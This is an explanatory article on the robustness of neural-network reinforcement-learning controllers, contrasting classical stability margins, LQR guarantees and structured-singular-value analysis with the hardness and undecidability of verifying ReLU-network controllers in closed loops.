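# Robustness of neural-network reinforcement-learning controllers: why proofs are hard and what tests in non-nominal environments show

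## Feedback control, learned controllers and the nominal model

Feedback control means measuring what a system is doing and adjusting its inputs in response, as a thermostat does for a room and cruise control does for a car. The rule that turns measurements into adjustments is called the controller. For most of the field's history, engineers have written this rule themselves and kept it simple, often using a weighted sum of the measurements. In reinforcement learning, a newer approach, a program runs a neural network as the controller in simulation, scores the outcome, and changes the network to raise the score. This approach is most attractive when the system is strongly nonlinear and a hand-built controller needs laborious tuning for each operating condition.

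Both kinds of controller usually depend on a model that is wrong in places. A car may carry more luggage than the designer assumed, a sensor may read high, or a command may take effect late. A controller is robust if it keeps working despite such differences. Engineers can often prove in advance whether a simple controller is robust to a whole range of differences. Such proofs are much harder for a neural network, so engineers mostly rely on tests.

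### A plant that runs away from zero

Engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, and use the same word for the equations that model it. The *state* of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines its future behaviour. For a pendulum hinged on a motorised cart, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pendulum's angle and its rate of change. A *measurement* is the information the sensors provide about the state, and it may be incomplete or slightly inaccurate. A *command* is the number the controller sends to the motor or valve.

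About the simplest plant that needs control has one number, x, for its state and one number, u, for its command:

dx/dt = x + u

The rate of change of x equals x plus the command u, with time in seconds. The target is x = 0. Without a command, x grows at a rate proportional to its size, as a broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. A starting value of 0.01 doubles every 0.7 seconds and passes 200 within ten seconds.

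Commands computed in advance can fail if the starting state is slightly different from the one assumed. If x starts at exactly 1, the schedule u = −2e^(−t) brings it smoothly down to zero. But if x starts at 1.001, the extra 0.001 grows as any uncontrolled x does, and after ten seconds the plant is off target by 22. Feedback avoids this by repeatedly computing u from the current x. Plant and controller then form a *closed loop*, in which each command changes the state and therefore the next measurement and command.

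The classic rule is a *linear controller*, u = −kx, where the fixed number k is the gain. Substituting this into the plant equation gives dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so x shrinks for any k above 1. With k = 2, x falls to about 37% of its value every second, whether it began at 1 or at 1.001. A linear controller for the cart and pendulum is completely described by four gains, one for each state number. It multiplies each state number by its gain and adds the results.

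"Stable" has a loose meaning and a stricter one. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a textbook on feedback, gives the loose one as "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". In the stricter sense, a target is stable if, for any chosen distance, the state stays within that distance of the target whenever it starts close enough. If the state also converges to the target, the target is asymptotically stable, which is what engineers usually want from a controller.

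The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target. For the one-line plant with u = −2x, it is the whole number line, as long as the motor can deliver any command. Real motors have limits, so suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. At x = 0.9, the strongest command still moves x back toward zero, because 0.9 − 1 is negative. At x = 1.1, it is too weak to do so, and x grows without limit under any controller. The region of attraction has shrunk to the states between −1 and 1, although the loop behaves exactly as before close to zero.

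### A neural network as the controller

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units are enough to reproduce the linear controller above:

u = −2·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x)

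This equals −2x for every x. Changing one of the two outer weights bends the line at zero, and adding more units lets it bend in more places. When a network serves as the controller, the function it computes is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning.

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, built a policy of this kind for a real cart and pendulum. The four state numbers feed 36 ReLU units, those feed ten more, and a last weighted sum gives the motor voltage. Written out, with z for the state, W for the weights and b for the added constants, the controller is

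V = 10·(b₃ + W₃·max(0, b₂ + W₂·max(0, b₁ + W₁z)))

The formula fits on one line but has 561 parameters, where a linear controller would have four. It divides the state space into many regions. Within each region, the voltage is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, and the weights change from one region to the next. This is a small network for a control law.

### Training on one model

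Reinforcement learning finds those 561 numbers from a description of the task. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual form of this description. At each time step the plant is in some state, the policy outputs an action (here, the command), the plant moves to a new state, and a formula gives a number called the reward. An *episode* is one run of finite length. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

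Xu and Tran trained their network in simulated episodes. Each began with the pendulum almost upright and the cart almost central and still, with all four state numbers drawn at random between −0.08 and 0.08. Every hundredth of a second, the network produced the mean and spread of a bell curve, the program drew a voltage at random from that curve, and the simulator advanced the cart and pendulum by one step. The reward was 1 for each step on which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. The episode ended if either went outside its limit. The program then adjusted the weights and began another episode, until the policy could balance the pendulum for nearly 20 simulated seconds. On the real cart, Xu and Tran used the mean as the voltage instead of drawing one at random.

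The adjustment followed an old method called REINFORCE. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, the program goes back through the episode and, for each step k, changes the weights θ by

η · γ^(k−1) · G_k · ∇ log π(a_k | s_k)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action taken, a_k, becomes more probable in the state s_k. G_k is the total reward from that step onward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and η sets the size of the change. So the method makes actions more probable when they lead to high returns, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains it, and less probable when they lead to low ones. (With a reward that is never negative, the plain rule pushes up every action it has tried. The actions from long episodes get a harder push, and the rest lose out by comparison.)

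On the one-line plant, an untrained network might give a mean command of −0.8 at x = 1, which is too weak to stop x from growing. If a random draw gives −1.3 instead, x starts to fall and the episode lasts longer than most, so the update shifts the mean at x = 1 towards −1.3. After thousands of episodes the network has something like a stabilising rule, though it was never given the plant equation.

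Training raises the average score over random starts on one model. This score does not measure stability. Under Xu and Tran's reward, a cart that shakes back and forth within the allowed 0.2 metres scores as well as one that stands still. The model also tends to be easier to control than the real system. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues contrast real systems, which have delays and noise, with a simulator in which the state is fully visible and there is no latency.

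Xu and Tran trained the same network with the same reward on two models of their cart and pendulum, a detailed one and a textbook simplification that left out friction, among other things. Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation. The policy from the simplified model did so even when simulated on the detailed model, although the cart strayed a little past its limit. On the real cart, that policy failed in three runs out of five, and in the other two it kept the pendulum up but shook constantly. The policy from the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. Five runs per policy on a single rig is not much evidence, but the difference was large and had barely shown in simulation.

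The model that a designer treats as the reference is the *nominal* model. Cortez, Peter and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Missile Autopilot Design*, worked on a simulated flight-control task and used the term *nominal agent* for a policy whose training took place on that model alone. A *non-nominal environment* is the same model with a deliberate error in it, and they built three kinds:

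- *Latency* is the time between a measurement and the moment the resulting command acts, so that the plant at x = 1 may be receiving the command that suited x = 0.9.
- *Estimation error* is a difference between the true state and the state that reaches the controller, such as 1.05 in place of 1.
- *Parametric uncertainty* is error in the model's constants, as when the real plant obeys dx/dt = 1.2x + u and the designer assumed a 1 in place of the 1.2.

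### Robust, and proved robust

A controller's robustness depends on the controller and the plants it might meet. Whether anyone can prove it robust also depends on the mathematics available. The two-unit network above is exactly as robust as u = −2x because it is the same function. A network that spread this function over 46 units with untidy weights would be just as robust, but the one-line proof would no longer be apparent from the network.

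The vocabulary of the field encourages the confusion. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write out the aim of "robust reinforcement learning" in its classical form. Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward J(π, P₀) on the nominal model P₀. The robust version replaces P₀ with a set of models and looks for the policy whose *worst* score over the set is highest:

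maximise over π the smallest J(π, P) for P in the set

An algorithm is called "robust" because its designers aimed for robustness, but a network trained with it may fall well short of that goal. Chen and colleagues tested 17 such algorithms under 273 combinations of disturbances. The robust methods beat the standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew.

Formal guarantees are possible for some neural controllers. Cortez and colleagues say that a guarantee for a neural-network agent cannot be given "in the same terms" as one for a linear controller, but it may be possible in other terms. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a conventional controller that plans ahead at every step and is designed to tolerate a stated amount of error in its commands. A neural network then replaces that controller.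 If the network's commands differ from the original controller's by no more than the stated amount all along the system's path, the original guarantees of stability and safety still hold. Cortez and colleagues had no such construction, so they ran their nominal agent in the non-nominal environments and recorded how it performed.

A proof can cover infinitely many plants without simulating any of them, whereas a test record covers only the cases tested. Suppose the true plant is dx/dt = ax + u, where a could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Under the controller u = −2x, the loop becomes dx/dt = (a − 2)x. Because a − 2 is negative throughout that range, x returns to zero for every such plant and every starting state.

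Xu and Tran estimated the region of attraction by simulating their controllers on the detailed model from 80,979 starting states, for 40 seconds each. The policy trained on that model succeeded from 57% of them, and the policy trained on the simplified model from 20%. These percentages compare the two policies but do not measure the size of the region, because Xu and Tran concentrated the starts around ones that had already worked. The samples left a gap close to the upright position, which Xu and Tran assumed was safe because successful starts surrounded it. That is sensible, since states near upright ought to be the easiest to control, but they ran no simulations from inside the gap.

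It is easy to build a case on the one-line plant where such a guess is wrong. Three ReLU units added to the network that computes −2x can put a small spike on the command, 0.28 high at x = 0.51 and zero outside the interval from 0.50 to 0.52. In tests from x = 1 on plants with a = 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, x returns to zero every time, with at most a brief slowing. With a = 1.5, x slides down to about 0.51 and stays there, so the controller succeeds in all five tests but does not work for every plant in the set.

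## What a robustness guarantee says for a linear controller

Five tests missed the spike in that last network because it was so narrow. A linear controller cannot have such a spike. If plant and controller are both linear, the closed loop obeys *superposition*, which means the motion from the sum of two starting states is the sum of the motions from each. The run from x = 1 is therefore the run from x = 0.01 multiplied by a hundred. A linear model of the cart and pendulum has four state variables, so runs from four well-chosen starting states determine the outcome from every other, because every starting state is a weighted sum of those four.

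That covers all the starting states of one plant. A robustness guarantee must cover a range of plants, called the *uncertainty set*, and engineers use sine waves to establish one.

### One curve and one point

A linear plant with fixed constants responds to a sine wave with another sine wave of the same frequency, with only its size and timing changed. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, we can find that change by replacing the derivative with multiplication by a symbol s, which gives s·x = x + u, so x = u/(s − 1). The ratio 1/(s − 1) is the plant's *transfer function*. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, makes this ratio a complex number. Its length is the factor by which the plant scales the wave, and its angle, the *phase*, is the shift in timing, where 360° is a full cycle.

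A signal that travels once round the loop passes through the plant and through the controller's gain of 2, so the loop's transfer function is

L(s) = 2/(s − 1)

with the minus sign of u = −2x kept aside. Suppose that L(jω) were exactly −1 at some frequency. A wave of that frequency would come back the same size and upside down, the minus sign would turn it upright, and the loop would oscillate for ever with nothing driving it. That is the border between stable and unstable.

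The Nyquist criterion, which dates from 1932, turns this observation into a complete test for stability. It uses the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω runs from minus infinity to infinity, and the number of *unstable poles* of L, which are the values of s with a positive real part at which L becomes infinite. The closed loop is stable exactly when the curve goes round the point −1 counterclockwise once for each unstable pole. Here L has one unstable pole, at s = 1, which corresponds to the e^t growth of the uncontrolled plant. The curve is a circle of radius 1 centred on −1, traced once counterclockwise, so the loop is stable.

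This method is unnecessary for a one-line plant, where stability follows directly from 1 − 2 being negative, but it is useful when the plant is uncertain. The proofs in *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) use a continuity argument. The closed loop's behaviour changes gradually as the plant does, so a stable loop cannot become unstable without the curve first touching −1. If no plant in the set puts the curve on −1, then every plant in the set gives a stable loop.

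### Gain, phase and delay

Seiler and colleagues multiply the loop L by a factor f, normally equal to 1, and ask how far f can move from 1 before f·L reaches −1.

If f is a positive real number, it changes the strength of the loop, as a weak motor or an overestimated mass would. The range of f for which the loop stays stable is its *gain margin*. In the example, the curve crosses the real axis at −2, so halving the gain moves the crossing to −1. Increasing the gain enlarges the circle, which still encloses −1. The loop is therefore stable for any f above one half, with no upper limit, which agrees with the equation dx/dt = (1 − 2f)x.

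If f rotates the curve without changing its size, the limit on that rotation is the *phase margin*. This is the angle between L and the point −1 at the *crossover frequency*, where L has length 1. Setting 2/√(1 + ω²) equal to 1 gives ω = √3, about 1.73 radians per second. At that frequency, L has an angle of −120° and the point −1 lies at −180°, so the phase margin is 60°.

A time delay of τ seconds turns the curve by ωτ radians, which is little for slow waves and a lot for fast ones. The *delay margin* is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency:

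(π/3)/√3 ≈ 0.60 seconds

The same figure comes from counting cycles. A wave at crossover takes 3.6 seconds per cycle, and 60° is a sixth of a cycle. With a longer delay the corrections arrive so late that they feed the swing they should be damping. (A loop can have several crossover frequencies. The delay margin is then the smallest of the quotients.)

These margins need not rise and fall together. Under u = −kx the crossover frequency is √(k² − 1) and the phase margin is the angle whose cosine is 1/k:

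| Gain k | Crossover (rad/s) | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 60° | 0.60 s |
| 4 | 3.87 | 76° | 0.34 s |
| 10 | 9.95 | 84° | 0.15 s |

A designer who looked only at the phase margin would choose k = 10 and get a quarter of the delay tolerance.

Each classical margin holds only when the other errors are absent. The row for k = 4, for example, also describes the original loop, u = −2x, with its gain doubled. The original loop stays stable with either a doubled gain or a delay of 0.4 seconds, but the two together make it unstable, because doubling the gain cuts the permitted delay to 0.34 seconds.

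### Margins that come with optimality

A gain margin from one half upwards and a phase margin of 60° are a well-known pair in control theory. They belong to the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, the controller that minimises a running total of squared errors and squared commands:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The matrix Q sets the penalty for being off target, and R sets the penalty for using the motor. For the one-line plant both are single numbers, q and r, and the optimal rule is u = −kx with k = 1 + √(1 + q/r). As q shrinks to zero, k falls to 2, so u = −2x is the limiting case in which only motor use is penalized.

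Rudolf Kalman showed that every single-input regulator of this kind satisfies

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

as Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) recount in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*. The left side is the distance from the curve to −1, so the curve never enters the circle of radius 1 around that point. Both margins follow by school geometry. The circle covers the real axis from −2 to 0, so the curve can cross the negative axis only at −2 or beyond, and no factor above one half can bring such a crossing onto −1. For the phase, take a point of the curve at distance 1 from the origin. It is also at least 1 away from −1. The triangle formed by the origin, −1 and that point has two sides of length 1 and a third at least as long, so its angle at the origin is at least 60°.

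The curve for u = −2x runs along the edge of the forbidden circle, so the controller's margins equal the guaranteed minimum. The rule u = −1.5x also stabilises the plant, but its curve comes within 0.5 of −1. No cost of this form makes the rule optimal, and its phase margin is only 48°.

The question is harder with several inputs, because their gains can drift at the same time. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace interest in the problem to some embarrassing results around 1975. In one design study, a controller from optimal control theory made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. P. K. Wong proved the result for gains in a master's thesis that year. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, gave a fuller result that also covers phases and some nonlinear and time-varying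 changes. The loop stays stable if all the input gains change at once, each by its own factor above one half, or if all the phases shift at once by up to 60°. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not cover gains and phases changing together.

The result has conditions:

- The controller must receive the full, true state. An estimator that fills in unmeasured states can take the margins away.
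- R must be diagonal, so that each command has its own separate price. Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a regulator with a non-diagonal R whose gain margins are as small as one likes.
- The cost must not contain products of states and commands. Miller (1992) found that the guarantee lapses when it does.
- Either the cost must penalise every nonzero state, or the uncontrolled plant must have no pole exactly on the border between decay and growth.

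The result also does not guarantee a minimum delay margin. With q/r = 80, the optimal gain is k = 10, for which the table lists a delay margin of 0.15 seconds. Heavier penalties on x reduce the delay margin towards zero, even though the phase margin stays above 60°.

Tsitsiklis and Athans extended these margins to optimal regulators for nonlinear plants, provided that the controller measures every state, the command enters the plant equation linearly and the cost is quadratic in the command. But the controller has to be exactly optimal, and such a controller can seldom be found for a nonlinear plant, whereas a standard matrix equation gives it for a linear one.

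### Covering more kinds of error

The doubled gain with a 0.4-second delay calls for a margin that lets gain and phase vary together. A *disk margin* does this by letting f be any complex number inside a disk around 1. In the symmetric version that Seiler and colleagues describe,

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α

and the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every such f. It takes one line to compute. With S = 1/(1 + L), the margin is 1 divided by the largest value of |S − ½| over all frequencies. For u = −2x that largest value is 1.5, at ω = 0, so α = 2/3. The disk then runs from a halving to a doubling of the gain, and allows a phase shift of up to 36.9° when the gain is right.

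These figures are lower than the classical ones because a symmetric disk allows the gain to rise and fall by the same factor, and this loop tolerates a decrease less well than an increase. If the disk is skewed towards larger gains, it grows into the half-plane of all f with real part above one half. This restores the classical margins, which allow any gain factor above one half or a phase shift of up to 60°, and also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. For example, a loop that has lost 40% of its gain can still tolerate a phase shift of about 34°.

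A loop can have good classical margins but a very poor disk margin. Seiler and colleagues give an example with a 45° phase margin and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1, whose Nyquist curve passes so close to −1 that a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable. They observe that engineers who shaped simple controllers by hand seldom produced such loops, but that an automatic search over a rich class of controllers may improve both classical margins while making the combined one worse. Reinforcement learning automatically searches a very rich class of controllers, so it may have the same problem.

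#### The small-gain theorem

A disk margin still treats the unknown as a factor applied to each sine wave. The *small-gain theorem* allows a much wider class of unknowns, including nonlinear and time-varying ones. It applies to two stable systems connected in a feedback loop, where the gain of each system is the most it can amplify any signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop, and the loop is stable. Safonov and Fan recall that in 1975 control theorists still saw this theorem as an "exotic plaything" for specialists in nonlinear systems.

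To use it, write the true plant as the model multiplied by (1 + Δ), where Δ is everything the model gets wrong. Some algebra shows that Δ forms a ring with T = L/(1 + L), which for the example is 2/(s + 1). If Δ is linear and stable, the loop is safe as long as

|Δ(jω)| < √(1 + ω²)/2 at every frequency

The loop is guaranteed to stay stable even if the model is wrong by up to half at low frequencies and by much more at high ones. If the designer assumed an instant motor but the real one responds with a lag, following 1/(1 + τs), the inequality holds for every lag τ below one second. At exactly one second the loop oscillates forever, so the bound cannot be loosened in this case. If Δ may be nonlinear, its gain must stay below one half, with no extra allowance at high frequencies.

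The theorem is conservative because it uses only the size of Δ. If the only error is a factor multiplying the loop gain, the theorem guarantees stability for factors from 0.5 to 1.5, although the loop remains stable for any increase in gain.

#### H-infinity design

Margins and the small-gain test measure the robustness of an existing controller. *H-infinity design* searches for the most robust controller by minimizing a chosen H-infinity norm, which is the peak magnitude of a transfer function over all frequencies. For the one-line plant with u = −kx, the peak of T is k/(k − 1), so raising k from 2 to 10 increases the tolerated size of Δ from 0.5 to 0.9. The tolerated size can never reach 1, because Δ = −1 represents a dead motor and the plant is unstable without a working one.

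However, k = 10 was much worse for delay in the table. Delay causes little error at low frequencies and a great deal at high ones, so a limit on Δ that is the same at every frequency represents it badly. Designers therefore multiply T by a weight that is large where they trust the model least and minimise the peak of the product, which optimises the controller against the errors that the weight describes.

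Seiler (2018), in *Enhancing Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, reports flight tests of an H-infinity controller designed to damp flutter on a small aircraft with flexible wings. Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration that starts above a certain airspeed. The controller added damping at its design speed of 23 metres per second, but it did not raise the flutter speed, which Seiler attributes to the design objective and the test plan. Two controllers of other kinds also added damping at 23 metres per second, and with them the aircraft flew beyond the speed at which it flutters without control.

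#### The structured singular value

So far we have treated Δ as a single block. Real errors arise in separate places, and checking each place on its own can badly overstate robustness. Seiler and colleagues give the example of a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs. Each input tolerates any positive gain and has a phase margin of 90° when the other is left unchanged. But the satellite becomes unstable when one gain is 10% low and the other is 10% high.

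A lumped Δ accounts for this, but it also includes errors that may be physically impossible, such as a leak from one channel into the other. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe a two-input loop for which the lumped test guarantees stability only for gains between 0.93 and 1.08, though each channel tolerates any increase in gain. This narrow range is correct if leaks can occur, because a small one makes the loop unstable, but it is too conservative if the hardware rules them out.

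The *structured singular value*, written μ, keeps the separate unknowns separate. Let M be the matrix that describes the rest of the loop at one frequency, and let Δ be a matrix with one unknown for each source of error on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest such Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

The determinant replaces the distance to −1 used for a single loop. A large μ means that a small combination of errors can bring the system to the border of stability. The margin against all the errors together is 1 divided by the peak of μ over frequency. For the satellite, this margin allows both gains to vary independently between 0.905 and 1.105.

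The effect on an ordinary design is milder but still considerable. For an aircraft pitch controller that Seiler and colleagues analyse, the guaranteed gain range is 0.44 to 2.26 with uncertainty only at the plant input. It narrows to 0.65 to 1.54 when the modelled vertical force and pitching moment are uncertain too.

### What the calculation costs

Many model errors are errors in real parameters, such as a mass or an aerodynamic coefficient, and μ can treat them as real. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues, 1994) proves that computing μ is then NP-hard, so any known exact method can become impractically slow as the number of parameters grows. The proof shows that a fast method for computing μ would also quickly solve a problem already known to be hard, finding the maximum of a general quadratic function over a box. It rewrites the sides of the box as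 uncertain parameters and the function as the quantity that the engineer wants to bound.

Even approximating real μ is hard in the worst case. Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether real μ is zero, which would mean that no error, however large, does harm. An upper bound guaranteed to lie within a fixed factor of μ would be zero exactly when μ is, so computing it would answer that question. No fast algorithm can therefore guarantee such a bound, however large the factor, unless P = NP. If the unknowns are complex numbers, as in disk margins, computing μ exactly is also NP-hard, as Toker and Özbay proved in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (1998), but a standard fast bound exists whose error grows at most in proportion to the size of the problem.

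Engineers compute lower and upper bounds on the margin. In a MathWorks documentation example, the disk margin of an autopilot with two feedback channels lies between 0.6678 and 0.6691. The lower bound guarantees that no combination of errors below that size can destabilise the loop. This guarantee holds despite the hardness results, which affect only how far the lower bound may fall below the true margin. When that gap is large, an engineer may be unable to certify a controller that is in fact robust.

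### Where the guarantee ends

Every result above has the form "if the plant is in the set, the loop is stable", and someone has to choose the set. If the real plant is dx/dt = 2.1x + u, the earlier proof for u = −2x is still correct, but it doesn't cover this plant, and x grows without bound. Seiler and colleagues show measured responses of many hard disk drives beside the model used to design their controller. The two agree up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a rescaled frequency axis, and above that the gain and phase vary from drive to drive. The usual 45° of phase margin may be enough for a controller that works below that frequency, but not for a faster one. Choosing the set takes measurements and judgement, and a proof cannot make up for a bad choice. Lehtomaki and colleagues complain that the range of inputs for which a model holds is rarely written down.

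That range matters because most plants are nonlinear, and the linear model approximates them around one operating point. The guarantee then holds near that point, but the linear analysis does not determine how near. For example, if the motor is limited to commands between −1 and 1, the one-line plant keeps all its margins, but its region of attraction shrinks to the states between −1 and 1.

In this case the gain margin can be used to find the region of attraction, because a motor stuck at its limit acts like a weaker motor. At x = 0.8 the rule commands −1.6 but the motor delivers only −1, which is 62% of the intended gain. The fraction falls to one half exactly at x = 1, where the loop reaches the lower end of its gain margin and the region of attraction ends. With several states and a more complicated nonlinearity, the gain margin doesn't give the exact region. Lehtomaki and colleagues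 mention a practical case, the Trident's depth controller, in which a single actuator at its limit was enough to make the closed loop unstable.

Aircraft and missiles pass through many operating points in one flight, and their control surfaces become more effective as speed rises. Engineers commonly handle this with *gain scheduling*. They design a linear controller for each of several speeds and altitudes, and the flight computer blends from one to the next. Each controller can have its own proof, but the proof assumes constant conditions. A loop that is stable at every fixed condition can still be unstable while the conditions change.

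A system that is stable at every fixed value of a parameter can still be unstable when the parameter changes over time. For example, a mass on a spring with a little friction comes to rest at any constant stiffness. But if the stiffness quadruples whenever the mass is furthest out and drops back whenever it passes the centre, the spring pulls harder on the way in than on the way out, and the swing nearly doubles every half cycle. Slow changes are usually safe, but then it must be proved that the changes are slow enough.

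Tools for systems that change over time are less mature. Seiler notes that few numerically reliable methods can assess the robustness of these systems, and that the classical margins concern stability over unlimited time, which means little for a manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds. His group instead computes a bound on how far disturbances and model errors can push the system off course by the end of the manoeuvre. For a two-link robot arm on a set path, with an uncertainty of gain up to 0.8 at the second joint, computing this bound took 102 seconds. The calculation uses a linear model that changes along the path, so the bound applies only while the arm stays close to that path.

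## Why the linear proofs do not carry over to a neural network

Cortez and colleagues remark that nobody can guarantee a neural agent's robustness "in the same terms" as a linear controller's, but they give no argument for this. Four arguments of differing strength can be made for it: a network has no transfer function, exact checks on networks are hard to compute, bounds become loose over many time steps, and the plant often has no equations that a proof could use.

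### A network has no transfer function

The margins of a linear loop come from its transfer function. That function exists because a linear system scales a sine wave by the same factor however tall the wave is. The following controller does not:

u = −clip(2x, −1, 1)

Here clip leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and moves any other number to the nearer limit. The controller is a neural network with two ReLU units, because

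clip(2x, −1, 1) = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1) − 1

The network doubles a sine wave of height 0.4 to a height of 0.8. It halves a wave of height 2, cutting the tops flat at 1, and the flat tops add waves at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of the original frequency, so no single complex number per frequency describes both cases.

Engineers usually respond by linearising, which means replacing the controller by its slope at the target. This works well for a ReLU network, which is exactly linear within each of its regions. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the clipped network is u = −2x. On the plant dx/dt = x + u, it therefore has the same margins as that linear rule, which were worked out earlier. It tolerates any gain factor above one half, 60° of phase lag, or 0.60 seconds of delay, as long as x stays near zero.

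The margins do not measure how far from zero the loop works. The region of attraction runs only from −1 to 1, and the loop does not recover from any start outside it. The interval is the same as with the weak motor, but here a stronger motor would not widen it, because the limit is inside the network. The unclipped rule u = −2x has the same margins and recovers from every start.

Linearising at other points does not show whether the system returns to zero from them. Between 0.5 and 1 the network's slope is zero, so a linear model taken there describes a plant without feedback, in which small differences in state grow as e^t. The actual system still returns to zero from every starting point in that range.

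Training can also invalidate the linearisation at the target. Suppose one outer weight of the earlier two-unit network changes, so that the command is −2x on one side of zero and −1.5x on the other. The loop is still stable, but the command has a corner at the target, so there is no single slope to analyse there. If instead the network's output is too high by 0.05 everywhere, the loop settles at x = 0.05 rather than at the target.

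A control loop with a neural network can have stability margins, but they are local, meaning they hold only near the operating point where they were computed. Engineers have long worked with the same limitation when using a linear controller on a nonlinear plant. A neural network makes it worse because the slope of its output can change at many points that no designer chose.

### Exact checks are hard in the worst case

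An alternative to linearising is to analyse the whole network and check whether any input in a given box produces an output in a forbidden set. Without ReLUs, this would be a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. A linear program is a search for a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, and computers solve very large ones quickly. Fixing which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero also makes the network linear, so each combination gives a linear program. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 70 trillion for the 46 units in Xu and Tran's controller.

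Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the question is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve a large class of famously hard problems. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes

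1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c))

Each clause has the value 0 if all three of its parts fail and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

(The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof has to exclude. The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose lets x = ½ through. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) contains one that works: ε − x + max(0, 2x − 1), which is negative unless x is within ε of 0 or 1.)

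*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete for narrow networks, with a single input and layers four units wide, if their depth is not limited. Irregular weights can also encode a puzzle. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds networks for which the answer almost always stays the same after a small random change to every weight. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it follows that no exact checker is fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

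These results all concern the worst network in a family, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard. A particular controller may be manageable. In Xu and Tran's network, the 36 units of the first layer define 36 flat boundaries in a four-dimensional state space, which divide it into at most 66,712 regions. The ten units of the second layer divide each region into at most 386 pieces. So at most 26 million of the 70 trillion combinations can occur, and a computer can solve 26 million small linear programs.

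Katz and colleagues also proved properties of larger networks. They examined 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and could ignore many units altogether. However, these properties concern one piece of advice at a time, not a whole flight.

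Computational hardness does not distinguish neural controllers from linear ones, because the structured singular value, which engineers use to certify linear controllers, is also NP-hard to compute.

### A closed loop can be undecidable

Stability depends on what happens when the loop runs for ever, and here the results are stronger. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, studied systems of the form

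x_(t+1) = clip(A·x_t)

where A is a matrix and clip keeps every component between −1 and 1. This is a one-layer network that receives its own output as its next input. Without the clip, the loop is stable exactly when all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. With the clip, no algorithm can decide for every A whether all trajectories converge to zero.

The proof uses the clipped system to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Blondel and colleagues store the two halves of the tape in the digits of two numbers. Moving the tape then means multiplying one number and dividing the other, and combinations of clips select the rule that applies. They add an error signal, which stays at zero while the machine is running, and a switch, which stays at 1 only while the error is zero. When the machine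 halts, the switch falls to zero and forces every other variable to zero. Every trajectory therefore reaches zero if and only if the machine halts from every possible starting configuration, and Hooper had already proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given machine does this.

If a linear system with n state variables reaches exactly zero from every starting state, it does so within n steps. For clipped systems, Blondel and colleagues show that no computable function of n, such as 2ⁿ, bounds the number of steps this takes.

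Much about stability is still decidable. Close to zero the clip does nothing, so the eigenvalue test still settles local stability. If A is symmetric, the same test settles global stability, because clipping a vector can only shorten it. There is also a procedure that confirms every stable system. It first checks the eigenvalues, then applies the map repeatedly to the whole box of states until the image lies strictly inside the box, where the clip no longer acts. This always ends if the system is stable but may run forever if it is not, and there is no general rule for when to stop. Every stable system therefore has a proof, but there is no limit on how long it may take to find.

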